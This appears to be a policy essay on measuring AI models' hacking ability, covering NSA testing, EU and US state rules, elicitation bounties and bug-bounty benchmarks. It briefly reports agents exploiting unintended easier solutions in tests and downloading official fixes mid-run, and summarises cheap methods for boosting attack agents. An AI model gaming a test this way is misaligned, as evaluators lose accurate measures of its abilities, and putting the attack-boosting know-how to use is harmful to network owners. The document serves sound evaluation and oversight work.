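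Mingyan Liu makes a related complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors because they don't depend on money from AI developers. They would be less independent of the NSA, since the centers Liu names already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

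Companies also can't predict the label, and the effect on testing is harder to work out. A company's own score doesn't determine what the NSA decides, so the company gains less by keeping that score low than it would under a self-administered threshold. But a company can't plan for a burden if it doesn't know what triggers it. Semafor reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the arrangement favors the big companies that have read the rules.

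The agencies could probably avoid much of this damage by publishing the kinds of ability they test and roughly where the threshold lies, and keeping only the tasks secret.

The larger uncertainty may come from outside the order. In June, while export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two episodes as evidence that the programme is voluntary "in name only". The center is a persistent critic of Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes much the same argument. Just Security, a law and policy journal, counters that the administration couldn't lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would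 block an attempt. Both views can be right, because a company may have no legal duty to wait for approval and still expect trouble if it doesn't. This makes S large and nearly impossible to estimate.

### What Europe and the states require

The European Union's AI Act is mandatory, and its main testing requirement depends on how much computation was used to train a model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing. A low hacking score doesn't exempt the developer from this requirement.

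The Act's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out what an adequate evaluation involves. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act. Every signatory with such a model must assess four risks, one of which is cyber offence. The definition covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and includes both lowering the barrier for unskilled attackers and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws.

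The Code also requires signatories to draw out their models' abilities as well as realistic attackers could. They must guard against under-elicitation, for instance by adjusting tools, computing time and extra training. A test designed to produce a low score would breach these terms, but an official would still have to recognize that it was designed that way.

Signatories to the Code must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as doing their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluators if it shows that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The first exception should be hard to use for a new flagship model, given how fast models' hacking ability rose in 2026. The second is more worrying, because few outsiders can test at this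 level and the company judges who is qualified.

The results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. Further safeguards depend on how much risk the company finds, measured against tiers it defined itself, so the company still has some incentive to test weakly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The statute doesn't prescribe a hacking test, a level of effort or an outside tester.

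Its definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow on cyberattacks. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The clause on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks without meaningful human oversight, but not one that makes a human hacker far more effective. A critic found the same gap in OpenAI's High threshold.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This makes lying riskier, but a company that tests weakly and describes its tests honestly has still complied. A $1 million penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a flagship model.

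New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it also lets developers choose their hacking tests. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. These reporting rules may do more for cyber safety than the testing provisions if they cover accidents during testing, but Axios reported in September that state laws didn't cover what happened in the Hugging Face breach.

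Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit could correct the weakness in SB 53 if the auditor judges whether the hacking tests were hard enough. If the auditor only confirms that the company followed its own framework, a company with a lax framework will pass every year.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

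The accord had no public timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories and announced dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company promised to have a team of its own staff and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of December. By 31 January 2027, the companies are due to have minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee is due to have reviewed compliance at a meeting.

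The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This concerns how a model behaves and how well the company contains it. None of the announced milestones requires companies to measure hacking ability or depends on a score, so the accord gives them no new reason to test weakly. But an auditor who doesn't know how well a model can hack will struggle to judge whether the controls on it are strong enough.

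Companies have also disclosed worrying abilities without an obvious legal duty to do so. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that US developers had told them about discoveries affecting some current cryptography. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies assessed the findings with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. The agencies didn't name the affected systems, so outsiders can't check that judgement.

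### Does a government-run test remove the choice?

Defenders of the executive order can respond to the worry about weak testing by noting that the NSA, not the company, measures a model's hacking ability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the benchmark as groundwork for a mandatory system, because officials can't enforce a threshold they can't measure.

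This reply is right about a mandatory test, but the NSA's test is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, and adds that participants may face probing questions about their training data and earlier test results. The companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to decline, if they thought they could do so without retaliation.

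A company that takes part still influences its score. The NSA needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse hacking tasks, good tools, and a large token budget. The reported preference for models close to release could make such a version harder to get, since a nearly finished product usually has its safeguards on. Testing with safeguards on shows what the public could get from the model, but it may greatly understate what someone who stole the model could do.

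Government testers need money and skilled staff too. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the benchmark. The NSA presumably has plenty of people who understand hacking, but the civilian center that tests AI for the Commerce Department receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

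The order weakens the incentive to test badly but doesn't remove it. A law that made testing mandatory would do better, particularly if it covered every model above a certain size and penalized companies that withheld a capable version, but Congress would have to pass it. Even then, a review in the last 30 days before early release would come too late to address some of the danger, because companies run their models internally for months beforehand and, as the Hugging Face breach showed, can do damage while testing them.

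## Prizes for getting the most out of a model in hacking contests

A test run by a company or a government shows only what one team managed to get out of the model. Poor tools or a small budget can hold a model back, so the score is a lower bound on its ability, provided the model hasn't memorized the answers. Nobody knows how far the score is below the model's true ability.

An elicitation bounty is a prize for whoever gets the highest performance out of a model on a set task. Many teams try, and the best result is kept. If each of ten teams had an independent 20% chance of finding the right set-up, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded. Real teams read the same papers and use the same tools, so their failures overlap and the gain is smaller.

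### How far early tests fell short

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) argue for such bounties on behalf of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They start with two cases in which a second team got much better performance from a model than the first team had.

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some of its tasks involve a buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on these, and Meta concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt hacking any time soon. But Meta gave the model a whole source file and accepted only the input that would break the program, with no room to reason or experiment. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, built a system called Naptime that let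 the model browse the code, run Python and use a debugger over up to 16 steps. With Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one try and 1.00 with ten.

Extra tries explain little of this, since 20 tries under Meta's original set-up reached only 0.20. Wording mattered for weaker models. Meta's prompt didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a flaw, and adding a sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 tries from 0.26 to 0.72.

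On a harder set of memory flaws, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then found that some of the test programs had an unintended and much easier solution, and the score was 0.55 when they excluded it. A contest entrant who is paid by score would benefit from using such a shortcut and has no incentive to report it.

The other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school hacking challenges. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks the team kept (30%) with the original agent and one try. It solved 79 (92%) with five tries, after the team spent five weeks giving it more tools, more turns and instructions to reason and plan before acting. With the original agent, ten tries reached only 50%. Petrov and Volkov understate the improvement by reporting that GPT-4o rose from 40% to 92%,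 because the 40% was the older GPT-4's score.

Some answers may have been in the training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it still got nine right, although seven of those tasks were probably just easy. Memorized answers would have helped GPT-4o before the changes too, so they probably account for little of the gain.

### What $36 buys

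Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget and without outside help. The Princeton-led team used a freely downloadable model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and eight hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. They tested five methods:

- giving the agent more tries
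- allowing more steps in each try
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- letting the model redesign the agent's workflow.

The unimproved agent solved 58% of 36 InterCode-CTF test tasks in one try. Rewriting the instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Training on just 33 successful runs also helped.

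Much of such a gain can come from retrying. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An agent that succeeds in three of 12 runs has a 25% chance with one try and an 84% chance with five.

Counting retries is fair when an attacker can copy a program and work on it at home, but misleading for a login page that locks after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore measure the two situations separately, and the cheap gains come mostly from tasks that allow a fresh start. The 40% figure is weaker evidence about attacks on a live network with defenders watching.

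In the company evaluations that Wei and colleagues compared, Anthropic allowed 30 tries for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI allowed 12 for o3, but neither used the last three methods on the list. The team recommends that testers at least keep adding tries and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has. In the blog post *The "Bubble" of Risk*, Wei suggests that the cost of improving an agent could also matter in American negligence cases, which turn partly on whether a harm was foreseeable. If courts agreed, a company that missed an ability anyone could bring out for $36 would face a larger loss of its own (L in the payoff model).

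### Palisade's two contests

Palisade tested its idea in March 2025 by adding AI entrants to two contests run with Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking competitions and training. The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Entrants could solve all of them on their own computers. CTFtime, a calendar of hacking contests, listed the difficulty as "Very Easy to Medium" and the prize pool as $7,500, for which both humans and AI teams competed. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, was a large annual contest with 62 challenges, about two thirds of which required entrants to interact with outside machines.

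| Agent | Who entered it | AI vs. Humans: solved of 20 (rank) | Cyber Apocalypse: solved of 62 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics, a Spanish company | 19 (20th) | 20 (859th) |
| Claude Code, adapted | Palisade | 19 (21st) | 5 (2,496th) |
| FCT | A frontier AI lab | 19 (30th) | did not enter |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 (33rd) | did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 (34th) | did not enter |
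| Project S1ngularity | Independent entrant | 14 (65th) | did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 (66th) | 2 (3,199th) |
| Aider | Palisade | did not enter | 3 (2,953rd) |

Palisade set the difficulty of the first contest so that its older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half of the 20 challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent finished in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) instead reports that five of eight AI teams solved 19. It also reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 and that no AI team solved the last one.

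The first contest only weakly supports Petrov and Volkov's claim that crowdsourcing produced these results. Palisade's own Claude Code agent, an off-the-shelf coding tool with a prompt for hacking challenges, solved as many challenges as any outsider. Since the AI teams collectively missed only one challenge, the outsiders solved nothing that Palisade's agent couldn't.

Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished ahead of about 90% of the 8,129 registered teams, while Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade hadn't designed its agents to deal with outside machines, a blind spot of the sort a second team can expose. But only two AI teams entered, so the result shows the value of one good outsider more than that of a crowd. *Cybersecurity AI*, by CAI's developers (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), reports that they stopped their agent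 after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, so its 20 solves are a lower bound on what it could do.

### Where the one-hour figure comes from

From Cyber Apocalypse, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve challenges that take people about an hour. They used a measure from METR, a research organization that tests how long a task AI systems can handle. METR fits a curve for the chance that an AI solves a task, which can be written as

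P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time people need, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and b is 1, the agent solves 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The paper's summary calls the agents reliable at one hour, which is generous for a coin flip.

Hack The Box measures human time from when someone first downloads a challenge or starts its machine until they submit the answer. This includes breaks, which makes tasks look longer, but excludes people who gave up, which makes tasks look shorter. Petrov and Volkov refer to the median participant in their text, but their main chart uses the top 1% of human teams. Using a different percentage changed the estimate but kept it at a similar order of magnitude, so "about an hour" is a rough figure.

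### What has replaced those scores

The March 2025 results are a poor guide to current models. In November 2025 Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, in which 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human teams each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall and 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

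In the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, another Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents. Fifteen teams finished every challenge, up from three in 2025, though the organizers had changed the challenges and don't claim that agents caused the rise. Such a contest can't isolate the model's contribution. In March 2026 Tenzai, a start-up, claimed that its autonomous agent had beaten more than 99% of human participants across several contests, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026).

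AISI's Zero Energy range is probably the closest 2026 equivalent to Palisade's surprise. Its builders had expected the test to stay hard for models all year, but models overtook it sooner. A bounty for getting the most out of frontier models would now need tasks at least that hard.

### Who enters, and for how much

Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents. None accepted, and most didn't reply. One of the three research groups it invited took part, as did one of the two frontier labs it invited. The other three outside teams, including CAI's, joined without an invitation.

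Petrov and Volkov had expected the start-ups to want a leaderboard position to advertise. They guess that these companies had specific customers to satisfy, or proved themselves through bug bounties instead. But the advertising motive clearly exists, since Alias Robotics later called CAI "the World's Top AI Agent" for such contests in the title of its paper. Start-ups may prefer to advertise contests in which they have already done well. A contest that names its entrants beforehand and publishes every result makes such selective advertising harder. Anthropic entered Claude "quietly" in human contests throughout 2025 and described the results afterwards, although it admitted that Claude did worse than the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

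Money can't have been the main attraction. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent. *CAI* (2025) confirms that they won $750 for first place among the AI teams, which comes to $1.50 an hour. Imperturbable's developer had spent 17 hours for the same 19 solves, so the same prize would have come to $44 an hour. Counting all 500 hours toward one weekend is a little unfair, because Alias Robotics was also building a product, but even the whole $7,500 pool would have come to only $15 an hour.

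The expected pay is lower before the contest, when nobody knows who will win. If six AI teams have equal chances, a $750 prize is worth $125 to each, or about $7 an hour for 17 hours' work. To cover 500 hours at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, a sponsor would have to guarantee a team $50,000 or offer a $300,000 prize that it had a one-in-six chance of winning. Palisade got its results cheaply because people had other reasons to take part.

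NeuroGrid offered more, though accounts of the prize differ. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI won a $50,000 top prize, while *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes $50,000 in AI credits for the top three teams. 0ca, who finished fifth, began with a free model to save money and slowly moved to stronger ones. On the last day he tried OpenAI's Codex, which solved four more challenges, two of them rated hard. A sponsor would probably learn more by giving credits to serious entrants at the start than to the winners at the end.

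DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $29.5 million in prizes for its AI Cyber Challenge, about 3,900 times Palisade's prize pool. The contest was meant to advance AI for defence by funding tools that find flaws before attackers do. A sponsor that only wants to measure a model's hacking ability will find it harder to justify such a sum.

### Designing a better contest

CAI tied with several other agents on score and won its $750 because it captured its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team. Once entrants reach the maximum score, a prize meant for ability rewards speed instead. Harder challenges would help distinguish entrants by ability, and so would credit for partial progress, as on AISI's ranges. A fixed computing budget would stop a rich entrant from winning by outspending the others. David Slater of Armadin told Axios that the next tests should also measure how much effort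 or money an attack takes, which is closer to what a defender needs to know.

A contest can also score defence. In an attack-and-defence match, each side tries to break into the other's machine while repairing its own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a separate paper from the one on CAI's victories, describes 23 such matches between AI teams using Claude Sonnet 4. Agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases and patched a flaw in 54.3%. More than half the matches were draws, so ranking entrants this way would take many matches. A contest could also score agents by what real bug bounties pay, as the benchmark BountyBench does.

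The challenges have to be new in any format, and good ones are getting harder to write. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that, according to contest authors, models struggle most with puzzles that depend on guesswork and with software whose documentation is poor or contradicts its code. It would be better for organizers to choose challenges that resemble real attacks, because a contest filled with these puzzles and programs could produce reassuringly low scores that reflect the models' quirks.

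Proving that no human helped is also difficult. 0ca solved no challenge by hand, but he restarted agents that had given up and encouraged them to try something else. For five challenges, he worked with the model more interactively. He published most of the logs, so others can judge how much his involvement mattered. A stricter organizer could run the submitted agents itself, without human input, on challenges the agents' makers have never seen. LakeCTF, a Swiss contest described by EPFL (2026), has the opposite problem of keeping AI out, and its final brings ten human teams together in person.

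A real attacker would help the agent, so a test that bars human help may understate the danger. The organizer could report two scores, one for the agent alone and one for the agent with a human operator. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle* is a prize contest that openly tests people working with AI.

To pay for elicitation, and not for a model that was already good, the organizer can publish a baseline score b from its own agent and pay an entrant who scores s

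v × max(0, s − b),

where v is the price of each extra solve. At $500 each, CAI would have earned $7,500 in Cyber Apocalypse for beating Palisade's best agent by 15 challenges. In AI vs. Humans it would have earned nothing, because Palisade's Claude Code agent also solved 19. With React&Plan as the baseline, it would have earned $2,500. Whoever pays the prize should therefore not be able to choose the baseline after seeing the results.

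Luck also affects who wins. If ten equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving each of 20 challenges, they solve ten on average, but the best of them will typically solve 13 or 14. The organizer should rerun the leading agents on a second hidden set of challenges and base the prizes on those scores.

Petrov and Volkov recommend these contests to AI companies as a cheap check on their own tests. That will appeal to a company that wants to know what its model can do, but a company that would lose money by finding out, like company B in the payoff model, has no reason to pay for one. Anthropic did fund cash prizes for the high-school division of the 2026 iCTF, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026), but those went to students for solving challenges. Governments and charities are better sponsors of elicitation bounties, because a standing prize raises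 r, the chance that outsiders find what the company missed, whether or not the company wants it to.

### The risk of funding attack tools

An elicitation bounty pays skilled people to make a model better at breaking into computers. CAI is open source, so anyone, including criminals, can use what its developers learned. 0ca published replays showing how his agents solved each challenge.

In 2025 the prizes probably made little difference to attackers. Imperturbable's developer mostly adjusted prompts and used existing tools, and Palisade matched the leaders with an ordinary coding agent. Criminals already had a far bigger incentive, since Wei and colleagues put ransomware payments at more than a billion dollars a year. Wei and colleagues' own $36 experiment also required no outside expertise. Defenders who relied on the low published scores were the most likely to be surprised.

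This defence gets weaker as the prizes grow and the models improve. An agent that helps a 2026 model take over a realistic company network is much more useful to a criminal than one that solves high-school puzzles. A sponsor can publish the score and the cost of reaching it but show the method only to the model's developer and a few trusted testers. An independent referee could rerun the winning agent to confirm the score.

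For frontier models, the sponsor should also vet entrants and keep the agents on isolated networks. Vetting would deter some of the people who made Palisade's contests succeed, since three of its five outside teams came on their own initiative. Losing them would matter, but an open contest with models this capable would be hard to justify.

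## Software bug bounties as a measure of a model's ability

Ordinary bug bounties already supply tasks and prices, while an elicitation bounty needs someone to write new challenges and decide what solving them is worth. Companies have paid for real flaws for years, often at published prices, so a tester can give a model the same software and add up what it would have earned. Serious flaws add more to the total than trivial ones, and anyone can compare the total with the cost of running the model.

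### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test with 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws from real bounty programmes. The team, mostly at Stanford, set up each system with its servers and data, then wrote a working exploit for every flaw and a fix for any flaw that lacked one. One flaw, in the AI developer platform Lunary, let a user delete another user's project because the code didn't check who owned it.

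Each flaw comes with three tasks. In Detect, the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, and has to produce an exploit without any hint about the flaw. The exploit passes if it works on the flawed version and fails on one of the repaired versions, since it then presumably used the flaw that the repair removed. It also passes if it disrupts the system in certain ways, such as by taking down the server. In Exploit, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to use it for a specific purpose, such as deleting a particular Lunary project. In Patch, the agent gets similar details and has to change the code so that the team's exploit fails while the system's normal functions still work.

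A successful Detect earns what the programme paid for reporting the flaw, which ranged from $40 to $30,485. A successful Patch earns the separate reward for a repair, which averages about a quarter as much. Exploit, the task closest to an attacker's work, earns nothing because bounty programmes don't pay for it separately.

Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. "Custom" in the table means a simple agent that the team built. The token costs cover all 40 Detect tasks, including failures.

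| Agent | Detect: solved of 40 (bounties) | Detect: token cost | Exploit: solved of 40 | Patch: solved of 40 (bounties) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 ($1,350) | $185 | 23 | 35 ($13,862) |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o3 | 5 ($3,720) | $123 | 19 | 36 ($14,152) |
| OpenAI Codex CLI, o4-mini | 2 ($2,400) | $70 | 13 | 36 ($14,422) |
| Custom, o3 | 0 | $368 | 15 | 14 ($3,216) |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | $44 | 22 | 20 ($4,420) |
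| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 ($1,080) | $66 | 16 | 18 ($3,832) |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 ($1,025) | $203 | 27 | 24 ($11,285) |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 ($125) | $115 | 15 | 20 ($4,318) |

The agents were much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Together they earned $9,700 on Detect, but this total counts a flaw once for every agent that found it, while a real programme pays only once. The distinct flaws they found were worth $5,825, so no agent found the flaw worth $30,485. Memorized answers probably explain little of the earnings, since $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

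The choice of tools affected the results here, as it did in the hacking contests. The o3 model found five flaws when it used OpenAI's coding tool and none when it used the custom agent, which cost three times as much to run.

The dollar totals also depend heavily on a few flaws with large bounties. With the custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only four more repairs than GPT-4.1 but earned $6,865 more, probably because one repair in the set was worth $7,621. The number of repairs is a more informative comparison of the two models.

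Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents each flaw's category in a standard list of software weaknesses as a hint, and Detect income rose from $9,700 to $18,705. They note that the list has fewer than 1,000 entries, so a bounty hunter could work through the likely ones. This would be profitable only for someone who could guess well which categories to try. At the cost of the hinted runs, trying the 27 categories that occur in the benchmark using o3 with OpenAI's tool would cost about $2,600 and earn $6,630. Trying 1,000 categories would cost nearly $98,000 and find the same flaws.

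These agents all date from the first half of 2025. The conference version of *BountyBench* has lower minimum scores for custom agents, 17.5% on Exploit and 25% on Patch, presumably because it adds weaker models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* results page lists ten agents. No frontier model from 2026 seems to have a public score.

The Detect results are certainly out of date, though. Irregular has a suite called FrontierCyber that also uses real systems without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of its Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite. The challenges have no prices attached, and some allow an agent to use a known flaw, so they aren't a pure test of discovery.

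### SEC-bench Pro and its $20,000 bounty

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses software that is much harder to break. It has 344 past flaws, of which 103 are from Chrome's V8 engine, 104 from SpiderMonkey (Firefox's counterpart to V8) and 137 from the Linux kernel. Google had paid $1,540,750 for 86 of the V8 flaws, or nearly $18,000 each. The benchmark doesn't use these prices in its score, which is the share of flaws that an agent can trigger.

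The agent is told which source files to read, what type of flaw to look for and what kind of crash to expect. It then has 90 minutes to write a proof of concept, a small program that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this program on the flawed, repaired and latest versions of the software, and a language model judges whether the crash came from the intended flaw.

GPT-5.5 solved 201 of the 344 (58%) and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 106 (31%). Claude ran out of time on 208, but among runs that finished, it had the highest success rate on all three targets. The best open-weight model, GLM-5, solved 13. Lee and colleagues didn't test newer Claude models because safeguards blocked the work on the service they used.

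OpenAI has since adopted the benchmark. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives OpenAI's scores as 69.8% for the specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber and 63.1% for ordinary GPT-5.5. A company blog post, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, repeats OpenAI's scores of 85.4% for Astra and apparently 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's score for GPT-5.5 is almost five points higher than the one Lee and colleagues measured, so its later scores may also be a little higher than they would measure.

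Lee and colleagues found that their early results had overstated the models' ability in two ways. First, the models had internet access, and in some runs the agent downloaded the official fix. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux flaws with internet access and 106 in the final offline tests, though the grading had also become stricter. Second, the early grader ran every Linux program with administrator rights, and an attacker who already has those rights gains little from such a program. When the team reran GPT-5.5's 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user could reach, this time without administrator rights, 49 failed.

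The runs also turned up new flaws, because a program that still crashes the latest version may have found something nobody has repaired. There were three:

- a way out of V8's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain damage inside the engine, for which Google paid $20,000
- a second V8 flaw, which Google repaired without paying a bounty
- a SpiderMonkey flaw that turned out to be a duplicate.

Only the first counts if the measure is dollars. The model also didn't produce it alone. Lee and colleagues developed the proof of concept until it could run code of their choosing, and Google then accepted the flaw as exploitable.

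### What the price leaves out

A bounty is what one buyer will pay for one kind of product. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) separates several products that people tend to lump together as "bugs". A candidate report describes a suspected flaw. An accepted vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maintainer has confirmed. A proof of concept shows that the flaw matters. An exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to give an attacker control of a real, defended device.

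In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense reportedly offered up to $3 million for exclusive, working exploits for Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for iPhones. The top Chrome price is 150 times what Google paid for the V8 sandbox flaw, but that flaw would be at most one part of the chain of exploits Crowdfense wanted to buy.

Anthropic's work on Firefox shows how far a model can be from writing the most expensive exploits. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude exploits, or about $2,000 each. They worked in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its protections, but Firefox's other defences would have stopped both. Exploit tests on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra showed that newer models are much better at this. A score based on bounties for reported flaws would miss most of that improvement.

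Bounties are also a poor measure of harm. Pesoli and colleagues write that the price of a finding depends on its usefulness to the buyer, its scarcity, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the available alternatives. Damage to victims affects the price only as far as the buyer cares about it. A rich company may pay thousands for a flaw that a volunteer project would pay nothing for. If Hutchins is right that there is no bounty for Anthropic's OpenBSD flaw, finding it would have scored zero.

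The largest omission from this measure is flaws that are already public. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 884 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in 2025. About 71% were first attacked after the day of their official publication, when a bounty programme would normally no longer pay for them. A model that excelled at turning published flaws into attacks might earn no bounties and still be very dangerous. The same is true of a model that excelled at stealing passwords. Verizon found password theft in 22% of breaches, slightly more than the 20% in which attackers exploited a flaw.

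Prices also change. Google paid out more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and has since revised its Android and Chrome rewards with AI in mind. If models make some type of flaw easy to find, buyers should pay less for it, and a better model could earn less than its predecessor. BountyBench avoids this by keeping the original prices, but its totals will gradually stop matching what anyone could earn.

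Comparing bounty income with costs does answer the narrower question of whether hunting for flaws with a model is profitable. If it is, people will do it without a grant or a contest, and their results may reveal an ability that the developer missed or kept quiet about.

### Counting the failed runs

Pesoli and colleagues point out that the nearly $20,000 Anthropic spent on its OpenBSD search paid for about a thousand runs, which produced several dozen findings in addition to the famous flaw. People often treat the total as the price of that flaw alone. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average is between $417 and $833 per finding, before anyone has checked them.

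Their formula for the cost of a confirmed flaw is

(G + V) / (N × s),

where G is the cost of all the runs, V is the cost of checking the results, N is the number of candidate reports and s is the share that prove genuine. In Anthropic's work with Mozilla, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which 22 were genuine, so s was about 20%. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per genuine flaw. These are assumptions rather than Mozilla's actual costs.

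In the best Detect result in BountyBench, o3 earned $3,720 from five flaws using OpenAI's tool. Its tokens cost $123 across all 40 tasks, or about $3 per task. Counting only the successful tasks would put the cost at about $15. With the failures included, each flaw cost about $25 to find, and the bounties were still worth about 30 times the total cost.

But BountyBench's grader identified the five successes at no extra cost by comparing against repaired versions. A bounty hunter has to do this by hand. Suppose the agent produces one plausible report per task and checking each takes an hour at $100. The total cost is $4,123, and the hunter loses $403. At half an hour per report, the hunter makes $1,597. The break-even point is about 54 minutes, so profit depends almost entirely on checking time and very little on the price of tokens. An hour may be too pessimistic when the agent supplies a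 working exploit, since running it does part of the checking.

The example also overstates a hunter's returns, because every task contained a flaw that somebody had already reported. Real hunters sometimes search software that has no flaws left to find. If only one target in four held an unreported flaw, the hunter would have to search four times as many targets to earn the same income. Even at half an hour per report, the hunter would spend about $8,500 to earn $3,720.

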